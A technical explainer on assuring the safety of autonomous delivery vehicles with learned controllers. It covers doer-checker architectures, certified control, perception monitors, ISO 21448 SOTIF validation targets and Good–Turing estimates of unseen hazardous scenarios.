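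Their first theorem shows that no weaker requirement is enough. The probability of executing a nonviable action stays within a given limit for every doer if and only if the probability that the set contains one stays within the same limit. If every action in the set is viable, no doer can execute a nonviable one. If the set contains a nonviable action, some possible doer picks it. The highest probability with which any doer can execute a nonviable action is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains one.

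The checker does not have to list the set of commands that would pass. The delivery vehicle's checker tests one command at a time, but within a cycle it applies the same stopping-distance rule to the same measurement, and these determine the set. If the sensors overstate the distance by too much, the set is wrong, but further proposals in the same cycle do not make that error more likely.

When the guarantee holds whatever the learned component does, the system can safely let that component try again after a rejected action. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the checker reports which safety constraint the rejected action broke, and the learned component can submit another. If the checker rejects that one too, the fallback takes over. The paper proves that the retry does no harm, assuming the checker never passes an unsafe action in any state within its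 stated limits. The proof therefore doesn't cover a checker that errs 5% of the time.

### The no-bypass rule

The theorem also needs a no-bypass rule, which Wan and colleagues state in three parts:

- The system carries out the doer's proposal only if it is in the certified set, and otherwise engages the fallback.
- The doer has no other way to reach the motors, brakes or other actuators.
- The certified set does not depend on unverified information from the doer.

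The checker provides no protection whenever the doer can write directly to the actuators. The third part is stricter than necessary. A checker may use the doer's suggestions to remove actions from the set, since a smaller set cannot contain new mistakes. But it must not skip a check because the doer reports high confidence, since a doer that always reported high confidence would never face that check.

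Wan and colleagues assume a single checker between the doer and the actuators. If the steering and the brakes had separate checkers, engineers would have to reassess the risks, because one checker's decision could be safe or unsafe depending on what the other does.

### A bound that does not mention the doer

Let α_t be the highest probability, over all possible doers and everything that may have happened so far, that the certified set contains a nonviable action at decision t. Let η be the design-time risk, which is the probability that the system becomes unsafe even though the checker has made no mistake, for example because the fallback does not work as the engineers calculated. Over T decisions,

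P(safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

As in the cycle-by-cycle argument for Simplex, the system stays safe as long as the design-time calculations hold and every certified set is free of mistakes. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability that the calculations fail plus the sum of the probabilities of a mistake in each set.

The argument does not depend on how the doer chooses its proposals. Wan and colleagues allow even a doer that knows the true state of the world, the sensor errors and the contents of the certified set, and that plans its proposals over many decisions. Replacing the doer in the middle of a trip would not change the bound. A poor doer would still make the vehicle less useful, because the checker would keep engaging the fallback.

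Suppose that α_t is 10⁻⁹ and that the delivery vehicle's checker makes ten decisions a second. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the bound is

36,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

plus the design-time risk. The vehicle's target of one collision in 100,000 hours is 10⁻⁵ per hour, so even one mistake in a billion decisions would not be rare enough. Testers could not demonstrate such a rate in a reasonable time either. By the rule for clean test records it would take three billion decisions without a mistake, or about 83,000 hours, and the result would hold only for situations like those in the tests.

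The sum is pessimistic when mistakes last for many cycles, as they would if a dirty sensor overstated every distance for a minute. Wan and colleagues therefore offer a second form of the bound. The checker keeps a range of states that the system might be in, and Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside this range at any time during the trip. If the checker admits only actions that are viable in every state in the range, and does so by a fixed calculation with no randomness, the bound becomes

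P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + η.

The delivery vehicle's checker already works roughly like this. It subtracts 1 metre from every measured distance, so its decisions are safe as long as the sensors never overstate the distance by more than 1 metre. The stopping-distance rule then adds no risk, and all the statistical uncertainty is in the measurements.

The range has to cover every quantity that matters at once. Wan and colleagues warn that if engineers estimate 13 quantities separately, each with 95% confidence, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 estimates are right is only 51%.

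### Why the simulated car is outside the theorem

The theorem is consistent with the driving simulation, even though retraining the doer there made the car less safe while the checker stayed the same. The theorem limits the checker's error in the worst state that any doer could bring about, whereas Terrosi and colleagues measured how often their checker succeeded on average in the situations that a particular network got into. Their checker failed in at least 24% of those situations. In some of them it may have failed every time, which would make its worst-case error 1 and the bound useless.

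In the formula for the crash rate, c_k is 100% for every kind of situation if the checker is sound in every state and the fallback always works. Every term in the sum is then zero, however much training changes the rates r_k. If some of the c_k are lower, the crash rate depends on the mix of situations, and the safety case depends on the doer again.

Developers can therefore retrain or replace the doer without a new safety argument if they have shown that the checker is sound in every state within the operational design domain, and if they do not change the checker's measurements, its rule or the fallback. A high average success rate does not show that the checker is sound in every state.

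Evidence about measurements can also depend on the doer without anyone noticing. If the engineers derived the 1-metre allowance from trips with the old doer, a new one that passes closer to glass shopfronts might encounter larger errors. Error margins based on the physics of the sensor can support a guarantee for all doers, but Wan and colleagues point out that margins calibrated on one doer's trips do not by themselves support one.

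Some checkers are tied to a particular doer by design. For example, researchers can train a neural network to act as a barrier function for a given controller instead of deriving the function from physics. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for statistical evidence that such a function no longer holds, and can then stop the robot. In one experiment without the stop, 83 of 180 runs with a fault left the safe region. The monitor depends on the controller and the barrier function together, so developers who retrain the controller cannot assume that the old evidence still applies.

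### What the checker cannot tell apart

A checker can be sound in every state by never letting the vehicle move. Wan and colleagues' second theorem limits how useful a sound checker can be when its sensors do not detect everything relevant.

Take a paper bag and a rock of the same size lying on the road. Driving on is safe if the object is the bag and unsafe if it is the rock. Three numbers describe the checker's position:

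- α is its unreliability, the probability that it would let the vehicle drive into the rock.
- β is its lost usefulness, the probability that it would stop the vehicle for the bag.
- δ is how well its observations distinguish the two objects. It is 0 if they produce identical readings and 1 if the readings always differ. Formally, it is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two objects give to any set of readings.

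The theorem is that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The checker's decision depends only on its readings, so its probability of letting the vehicle drive on can differ by at most δ between the bag and the rock. It lets the vehicle drive over the bag with probability 1 − β, so it lets the vehicle drive into the rock with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

If bags and rocks produce identical lidar readings, a checker that lets the vehicle drive over 90% of bags will also let it drive into 90% of rocks. If their reflections differ slightly in strength, so that δ is 0.3, a checker that lets the vehicle hit at most 1% of rocks must stop it for at least 69% of bags. Hitting at most 1% of rocks while stopping for at most 1% of bags would require a δ of at least 0.98.

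No amount of computation can overcome this limit, because the limit depends only on the information in the readings. Looking longer helps unless the readings are identical.

Under the theorem, the checker cannot be both reliable and useful by guessing which object is in front of it, but the system can still operate safely with imperfect sensors. The engineers could choose routes where rocks cannot fall. The checker could also allow only actions that are safe whichever object is there, such as slowing down and steering around it, and engage the fallback if no such action exists.

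In practice, simple checkers often do worse than the theorem allows, because they ignore much of what their sensors record. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) want a checker to be *verifiable* (small enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (intervening only when necessary) and *sensitive* (preventing accidents in a wide range of conditions). They argue that a conventional checker for a self-driving car can have only two of these properties.

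If the checker brakes whenever a few lidar points are close, it will stop for falling snow, but if it brakes only for many close points, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that tells snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it would be much harder to verify.

### Simple sensors with known limits

One response is to keep the checker simple and state exactly what it can detect. *Perception Simplex* (2022) pairs a complete self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo, with a safety layer that uses a conventional lidar algorithm to detect obstacles. If the self-driving system misses an obstacle and there is a risk of collision, the safety layer stops the vehicle. The paper describes this design as compatible with all future improvements to the self-driving system, which is the same claim that the learned component can be retrained freely.

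The promise is more credible here than in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, although both checkers use lidar and conventional software. Bansal and colleagues, who build on Perception Simplex, explain that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least

y = kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Engineers can use this formula to set a maximum speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time for obstacles above a given height.

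Suppose that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. At 8 m/s, the delivery vehicle's checker must act at 12.2 metres, where it is guaranteed to detect anything at least 32 centimetres tall. At 12 m/s, it must act at 23.8 metres, where the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 44 centimetres tall. If the engineers want guaranteed protection from obstacles 35 centimetres tall, they can allow 8 m/s but not 12 m/s. The guarantee doesn't cover a kerb stone 20 centimetres tall at any speed, so the safety case would still depend on the doer for kerb stones.

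The guarantee also covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the only response is a full stop. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give the example of emergency braking that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal does not distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car much less useful. They find that extra sensors are very good at exposing errors in tasks with a geometric side, such as locating objects, but cannot adequately check purely semantic tasks, such as classifying them.

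Bansal and colleagues try to reduce needless stops by letting the safety layer use one learned output, the position of the lane. They argue that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles because the lane and obstacle detectors do not feed into each other, so a fault in one does not cause a fault in the other. But a wrong lane position could make the safety layer check the wrong strip of road, so the safety case would need separate evidence about the lane detector.

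### Making the doer supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, leaves the difficult perception to the doer without relying on its conclusions. With each proposed action, the doer must submit a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The checker only verifies the certificate. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

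For driving straight ahead, the certificate works as follows:

1. The lidar signs its readings cryptographically, so that the doer cannot invent or alter them.
2. The doer removes the points that it believes to be snowflakes, by whatever method it likes, and submits the rest.
3. The checker confirms that every submitted point is farther away than the stopping distance.
4. It also confirms that the points cover the whole width and height of the lane, with no gap larger than a set size.

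Each lidar point is evidence of a clear line from the sensor to whatever reflected the beam. If the points are dense enough, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the doer mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, the removal leaves a gap, and the checker rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to represent snow and plastic cables to represent branches. In the confetti, the checker accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. When they deliberately made the doer filter out the cables, the checker blocked the car. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the doer's part and the libraries it used, even though this doer contained no neural network. They proved by hand that the checker's code was correct, and used an automated solver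 to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

Certified control fits Wan and colleagues' framework even though the checker uses information from the doer, because the checker should reject a false certificate no matter who submits it. But this argument relies on accurate sensor readings. If a few readings are wrong, for instance because a mirror reflected the beam, a doer that can choose which points to submit might pick the wrong ones. This would be selection inflation again, with readings in place of actions. The density requirement helps because the doer would need many wrong readings in the same place.

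The second theorem also applies to this method, because a certificate contains no more information than the sensors recorded. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot tell a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and that it may miss a tall, very thin object. A bug that prevents the doer from producing a valid certificate on a clear road can also cause a needless stop.

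The most serious limitation for modern systems is that the doer must justify its actions with evidence that a simple program can check. Jackson and colleagues note that this conflicts with end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor readings directly into steering. Developers could add a separate program to search for certificates, but it would have to find one for every action the network proposes.

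### Learned monitors of perception

When no simple sensor or certificate is available, as when a car reads traffic signs, developers can train another model to recognise when the perception network is probably wrong. Ferreira and colleagues found that research so far did not allow definitive conclusions about how well such monitors work. Evaluation methods varied, experiments gave conflicting results, and several methods performed poorly when some of the same researchers retested them.

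Some of the best figures come from narrow tests. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor for a network that reads German speed limit signs. They added 25 combinations of artificial blur and haze to the images and measured the network's accuracy under each. The monitor then learned to sort images by whether the car should drive normally, slow down or stop driving autonomously, and it was right 92% of the time. But they tested it on the same two kinds of degradation used in training, and they call for more realistic trials. The monitor also assesses only the overall conditions, so it would not detect a misread sign on a clear day.

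*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that a monitor called FAME caught 29 of 31 cases in which a perception network failed without warning, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about one in five. In both missed cases, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The paper attributes these misses to a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor. The distinction matters little for a safety case, because the car might still hit the pedestrian.

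A larger test on recorded driving gave much weaker results. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor for a widely used network that finds objects in lidar data. The monitor uses the network's internal activity over several frames to estimate whether the network has missed a road user in the area ahead of the car. The network missed a road user in that area in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

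| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms on frames without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | Over 90% |

To catch 95% of the frames in which the learned component missed something, the monitor would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly move, and the monitor would still overlook one in 20 of those frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal and say that it cannot assure safety alone.

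The same test also casts doubt on designs that hand over control when a network's confidence is low. An alarm based on the network's highest confidence score did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that the network tends to miss objects in crowded scenes, where it is very confident about some of the others.

A monitor can also use outside knowledge. The one in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares a detector with a large general-purpose model to find people the detector missed, even when the detector's internal activity looks normal. This might catch different mistakes, but both models could miss the same people, so the engineers would again have to estimate the covariance.

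For any learned monitor, a safety case can cite only an average success rate, measured with a particular perception network. By Wan and colleagues' standard, that does not support a guarantee for every doer. After retraining the network, developers would therefore have to measure the monitor again on the new network's mistakes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes suitable measures for aircraft that land by camera, including the share of dangerous images that the monitor misses and the share of safe ones that it wrongly rejects.

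An accurate alarm is also of little use unless the system has a fallback that does not depend on the perception that has just failed. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of these monitors do not examine what happens after the alarm. Systems that depend on cameras usually either hand control to a human, who may not react in time, or brake hard, which is not always safe.

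## How does SOTIF deal with hazardous scenarios nobody has listed?

The ladder sticking out from the parked lorry defeats the delivery vehicle's checker even though every part of the checker works as designed. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so cases like this fall under its companion, ISO 21448. That standard addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

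A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance. If the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, the car cannot handle that sign, even if the programmers implemented the specification correctly. If a camera's range is only 60 metres, its performance is insufficient for a fast road. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep instead of supervising the car, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

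A carmaker that builds the doer to the QM grade still has to do this work. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), hazards rated QM under ISO 26262 also need their own SOTIF criteria and tests.

### From a road sign to an injury

One of ISO's examples is a car with automatic emergency braking that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. With some details filled in, the harm comes about as follows:

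1. The functional insufficiency is that the car's perception sometimes confuses large metal objects with vehicles.
2. The triggering condition is a sign just beyond a bend, which for a moment appears to stand in the car's lane.
3. The hazardous behaviour is that the car brakes hard on an empty road.
4. Another car is following closely, and its driver cannot stop in time.
5. The harm is an injury in the collision.

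The insufficiency may be present in every car of that model for years without hurting anyone, because it has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. Engineers can also intervene at several points in the chain of events that leads to harm. They could improve the perception, limit how hard the car brakes when its confidence is low, or switch the function off on roads with many such signs.

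Automatic emergency braking is itself a checker, with the human driver as the doer, so this is an example of a needless intervention.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous for the system in question:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The engineers change the system, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable | The engineers confirm that the system still copes after each change |
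| Unknown | The engineers search for these scenarios and estimate the risk from those they have not found | These do no harm, but nobody can tell them apart from the hazardous ones in advance |

A scenario can be unknown even if every factor in it is known. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes unknown factors from unknown combinations of known factors. For example, the engineers may have tested glare, a slippery road and a car cutting in, but never all three at once.

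Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the process that the standard sets out. In simplified form, the engineers:

1. Specify the system and look for hazards. They may drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis only if every hazard it leads to is generally controllable or harmless.
2. Set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable.
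3. Search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk looks too high, they modify the system or restrict its use, and repeat the analysis.
4. Test the known hazardous scenarios, on single components and on the whole vehicle.
5. Search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving for long periods on real roads.
6. Review the evidence, judge the residual risk and recommend for or against release.
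7. Monitor the vehicles in service, partly to find out whether the estimate of residual risk was right.

Under SOTIF, developers argue that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough, not that none exist. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the standard's goal of showing that the residual risk is "sufficiently low" and explains that this requires statistical testing for unknown scenarios. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise argues that developers can reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world.

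Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, separate uncertainty about unlisted scenarios from two more familiar kinds. Engineers may be unsure when a tyre will burst because bursts happen by chance, or because they have too little data to know how often tyres burst. They may also have a model of the road that leaves out overhanging ladders, and more data on tyres will not reveal that omission.

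### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

An acceptance criterion usually concerns harm, which is too rare to measure before release. Engineers therefore convert the criterion into a validation target, a result they can test for, such as a number of hours without a certain behaviour. ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify the criterion, including requiring the new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones or to prevent more harm than it causes.

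Needless braking by the delivery vehicle is a hazard because it can cause a collision from behind. Suppose that, for vans driven by people, such collisions injure someone once every 500,000 hours. The manufacturer applies a safety factor of two, so its acceptance criterion A is one such injury per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Most needless stops hurt nobody. An example in the standard's annex accounts for this with three factors, which here have invented values:

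- Exposure: another vehicle is close behind in 10% of needless stops.
- Controllability: in 5% of those cases, the driver behind fails to avoid a collision.
- Severity: 20% of those collisions injure someone.

If R is the rate of needless stops, the rate of injuries is R × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or R × 0.001. The highest tolerable rate of needless stops is therefore

R = A / 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻³ per hour,

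or one in 1,000 hours. By the rule for clean test records, the vehicles must drive about 3,000 hours without a needless stop to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 could do so in 30 hours each. Testing for injuries directly would take three million hours.

The thousandfold reduction in test time comes entirely from the three factors. If each factor were twice as high as assumed, the tolerable rate would be one needless stop in 8,000 hours and the test would take 24,000 hours. The safety case must therefore support each factor with its own evidence, such as recordings of how closely other traffic follows the vehicle.

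The number of hours required also depends on the confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level and uses 67% in its example. Reaching 67% would take 1,100 hours, and reaching 99% would take 4,600.

If the vehicle brakes needlessly after 2,500 hours, the engineers must start a new test, usually after fixing the cause. Extending the same test until the figures look good would give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. The engineers could have allowed for one needless stop from the beginning, but they would then have needed about 4,700 hours.

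Sequential tests let engineers examine results as they arrive, but they seldom shorten the minimum test. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the best-known sequential test can require less driving than the zero-failure test only if engineers accept at least a 92% risk of rejecting a good enough system.

The engineers can split the collision rate differently for the ladder. The rate of collisions with obstacles the checker cannot see is the rate at which the vehicle meets them times the probability that the doer overlooks them. If the engineers find no such obstacle in 1,000 hours of recordings, they can say with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets fewer than three per 1,000 hours. To stay within one collision in 100,000 hours, the doer may then overlook at most one in 300. About 900 staged encounters without a miss would show this with 95% confidence. The two 5%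 chances of error add up to at most 10%, so the engineers can be at least 90% confident in the result.

However, they can stage encounters only with obstacles they have thought of.

### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

Suppose the delivery vehicles have driven 100,000 hours, and the engineers have examined each hour for triggering conditions. Many conditions turned up again and again, but 40 of them turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hour brings a condition nobody has seen is

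(conditions seen exactly once) / (observations) = 40 / 100,000 = 0.0004,

or a new condition about every 2,500 hours.

This works because an hour removed at random from the record can be treated as the next hour of driving. It would have added a new condition only if it contained one of the 40 that appear in no other hour. If no hour contained two of those 40, the chance of that is 40 in 100,000.

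*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Biologists use it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will be a new species. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to the number of observations, so with 100,000 observations the main source of error is chance. The count could easily have been 30 or 50, which would give a new condition every 3,300 or 2,000 hours.

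The checker may still stop the vehicle when the doer behaves badly under a new condition, so meeting a new condition every 2,500 hours doesn't mean that someone gets hurt that often. If the known conditions cause no collisions, the target of one collision in 100,000 hours allows at most one in 40 new conditions to end in a collision. The best evidence on that share is probably how the vehicle coped with the 40 conditions it met only once. Even if it coped with all of them, the engineers could say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 7% of such conditions, and the target allows 2.5%. Conditions still unseen may also be harder, because the engineers have had no chance to prepare for them.

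The estimate also doesn't show what the unseen conditions are, how many there are or how likely each one is. The total of 0.0004 per hour could come from four conditions or four million.

The result also depends on what counts as new. Engineers who treat a ladder on a lorry and a plank on a lorry as separate conditions will find more conditions that occurred once than if they count both as overhanging loads. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the measures already taken against earlier failures would not prevent it. This is a practical rule for testing AI agents, but it would also suit vehicles.

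A 95% upper limit on the unseen probability may be wrong 5% of the time, even if testers choose in advance when to compute it. If they recompute it every week and stop as soon as it looks low enough, they tend to stop when chance has made it too low. Li and colleagues also construct a limit that, with the chosen confidence, holds throughout testing, so testers can stop whenever they like.

A condition seen once no longer counts as unseen, but one encounter is hardly a test, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a system's use falls in situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German consultancy's project report, uses methods from reliability engineering to estimate the risk from unidentified driving scenarios. One model it lists assumes that the number of discoveries grows as a power of the hours driven. If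 the engineers had found 200 conditions in 100,000 hours, and discoveries were growing as the hours to the power 0.2, the current rate would be 0.2 × 200 / 100,000, again one every 2,500 hours. Agreement between this model and Good–Turing would be reassuring, since only the growth model assumes a steady trend.

### When test driving differs from real service

All these calculations assume that the test hours resemble the hours in service. They often don't, because engineers prefer to test by day, in good weather and near the office.

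If the engineers know how the test hours differ from service, they can correct for the difference by weighting. Suppose that nights made up 5% of the test hours but will make up 30% of service, and that 8 of the 40 conditions turned up at night. Each night hour should then count six times (0.30/0.05), and each daytime hour 0.74 times (0.70/0.95). The weighted count is 8 × 6 + 32 × 0.74, or about 72, so the vehicles will meet a new condition about every 1,400 hours instead of every 2,500.

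Weighting cannot make up for conditions missing from the test. If no vehicle drove in snow, the engineers have no snow data to weight, so they must either test in snow or exclude it from the operational design domain. They also have to know which differences between the test and real use matter. Betschinske and colleagues like the idea of deliberately driving difficult routes and correcting for the difficulty afterwards, but found no study that had used it to justify a shorter road test. A route has so many features, from road shape to traffic, that their joint distribution is hard to describe.

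The delivery vehicle avoids some of this trouble by keeping to mapped routes, where the engineers can test on the same streets at the same hours.

### The heavy-tail objection

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that developers can find enough of the unknown scenarios by driving. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. The table shows what to expect from a billion miles of testing in each world. The last two rows add the Good–Turing calculation.

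| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds found | All 100 | About 1,000 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind found | No surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Estimated miles until the next new kind | Too many to estimate | 1.01 million |

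With 100,000 kinds of problem, the developers would fix about a thousand and the car would be only 1% better. Koopman calls such a distribution heavy-tailed, because most of the risk comes from a very large number of very rare events. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail could make it impossible to make the car safe by driving it and fixing each failure.

Good–Turing estimation can reveal a heavy tail. In the second world, nearly every surprise is the first of its kind, and the estimate correctly shows that the fixes have barely helped. Developers who counted only the problems they had fixed would overestimate their progress. They need to look at the data because, as Li and colleagues explain, nobody can promise in advance that a given amount of testing will be enough without making assumptions about the distribution. However much testing is planned,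 a distribution could have a tail heavy enough to leave almost all the failures unseen.

Koopman's remedy is to build systems that stay safe when they meet something unforeseen, and the doer-checker pair is one way to do this. The doer, a learned driver, may need to recognise a sofa, a kangaroo or an overturned caravan to decide how to pass it, whereas a checker with a laser scanner needs only to detect that something solid is in the way. Rare, unforeseen hazards may therefore cause harm much less often with the pair than with the doer alone. This works only if the checker's sensors can detect the hazard and stopping is safe.

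In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) extend the criticism to safety standards in general. They think these standards place too much emphasis on specifically identified hazards for vehicles that drive in an open world without a human driver. The objection applies less to ISO 21448 than to ISO 26262, because ISO 21448 explicitly requires an evaluation of unknown scenarios. However, the quality of that evaluation depends on the search that precedes it.

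### Software that changes during validation

A fleet of 100 delivery vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, takes four months to collect 100,000 hours of driving. In that time the developers will probably retrain the doer several times and fix each problem they find. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly, which makes evidence from earlier versions hard to reuse.

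Some of the evidence still holds after a software update because it describes the world, such as the fact that there is a glass door on the route. But the software determines whether a glass door is a triggering condition, and the new version may have trouble with scenes that the old one handled well. The engineers must therefore go back over the uneventful hours as well as the 40 rare ones.

Engineers can do much of this by replaying recorded sensor data. Replay works well for the checker, because they can count how often it would have braked. It is less informative about a new doer, which might have taken another lane and received different sensor data.

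Betschinske and colleagues discuss a related shortcut for automatic emergency braking. Such a system often predicts a collision wrongly but rarely brakes as a result. Engineers can run the new software on recordings from older cars to estimate the share of wrong predictions that lead to braking. They then use road tests only to count wrong predictions, which takes less time than counting unnecessary braking because wrong predictions are more frequent. They must first show that the old recordings produce the same mix of wrong predictions as the new car would. The researchers regard this as an open problem and conclude that none of the alternatives they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

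The 3,000-hour test for needless braking is short enough to repeat for every release. Developers who retrain often would benefit from choosing validation targets about that long wherever they can.

### The DLR critique

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, examined the standard's arithmetic and found it wanting. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, make three main objections to the formula behind the delivery vehicle's 3,000 hours:

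- The factors leave out conditions that matter. The chance that a collision injures someone should depend on how hard the vehicle braked, for example, but the formula uses one figure for all collisions.
- The formula deals with one hazardous behaviour, although several may lead to the same harm.
- It treats the factors as known from field data, although they depend on the system. A vehicle that chooses busier roads will more often have someone close behind.

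The paper's example is a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. A self-driving car that fails to notice the ice may follow too closely and be hit when a plate falls. A car that notices the falling plate may swerve badly and be hit anyway. An engineer who calculated a target for each chain of events as if it were the only one would allow too much risk in total.

Putze and colleagues propose a sum in place of the single product. If T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event (a hazard in a scenario where it can do harm) and H the harm, then

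P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T),

where the sum runs over every known combination of T, B and E. Each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the chain.

The objections are correct, but developers can meet them by testing for longer. Suppose that the delivery vehicle can also cause rear-end collisions by pulling out too slowly. If the engineers give each behaviour half of the tolerable risk, the test for needless braking doubles to 6,000 hours. If a retrained doer then takes busier streets, and exposure rises from 10% to 30%, the test takes 18,000 hours.

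The repaired formula also needs many more numbers. The first in each chain, how often a triggering condition occurs, is the hardest to get. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) marks traffic data, proving grounds and simulation as unsuitable for estimating it. Proving grounds and simulation can show how the system behaves once the condition is present.

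The sum is an upper limit only if all harm comes from combinations the engineers have identified. A complete argument has to add a term for harm from other combinations. Part of that term is the rate of new conditions, which Good–Turing estimation can provide, multiplied by the share of them that end in harm.

Putze and colleagues also found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although many of its other definitions rely on the term. None of the binding clauses they examined requires anyone to quantify the risk. A manufacturer can therefore comply with the standard using qualitative judgements alone, so a reader of the safety case has to check whether its argument is qualitative or quantitative.

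ISO is now revising the standard and could correct these points. The German standards institute DIN's project page, *Road vehicles*, says the work started on 14 October 2025. ISO's project record for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that the second edition was still a working draft on 3 July 2026. The 2022 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one. The approach is also spreading to other machines. ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* is already a committee draft.

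### Insufficiencies in the checker

ISO 21448 applies to both the checker and the doer. In one of ISO's examples, the monitor is a camera that checks whether the driver of a partly automated car is paying attention. The car may steer wrongly under one triggering condition, and the camera may miss an inattentive driver under another, such as the driver wearing sunglasses. For anyone to get hurt, both conditions must occur while the driver is not paying attention.

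The delivery vehicle's checker has insufficiencies of its own, some in its rule and some in its sensors:

| Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner covers only one height | A ladder sticks out above that height | The checker doesn't brake |
| The rule assumes that obstacles stand still | A van reverses towards the vehicle | The checker brakes too late |
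| The rule assumes a dry road unless the rain sensor reports water | Wet leaves cover the road after the rain has stopped | The vehicle needs more distance than the checker allows |
| The rule treats every dense group of laser points as solid | Steam rises from a drain | The checker brakes needlessly |

The checker's code could be provably correct in all four cases, but the checker would still be imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense.

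An annex to the standard lets engineers set easier validation targets for parts that back each other up, provided that they share no functional insufficiency. For a doer and a checker, the engineers have to ask whether each triggering condition defeats one part or both. Sunglasses hide a driver's eyes from the camera without affecting the steering, but a glass door may be invisible to both the doer's cameras and the checker's laser, in which case that one condition is enough to cause a collision.

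The engineers can apply Good–Turing estimation separately to such shared conditions. Suppose 2 of the 40 conditions seen once would have defeated both parts, but a safety driver stepped in. New conditions of this kind would then turn up about every 50,000 hours, twice as often as the target allows. Because the count is so small, the true rate could be much higher, perhaps one in 16,000 hours. Even with a count of zero, the engineers could not rule out a rate of one in about 33,000 hours, so this method is still subject to the limits of clean test records.

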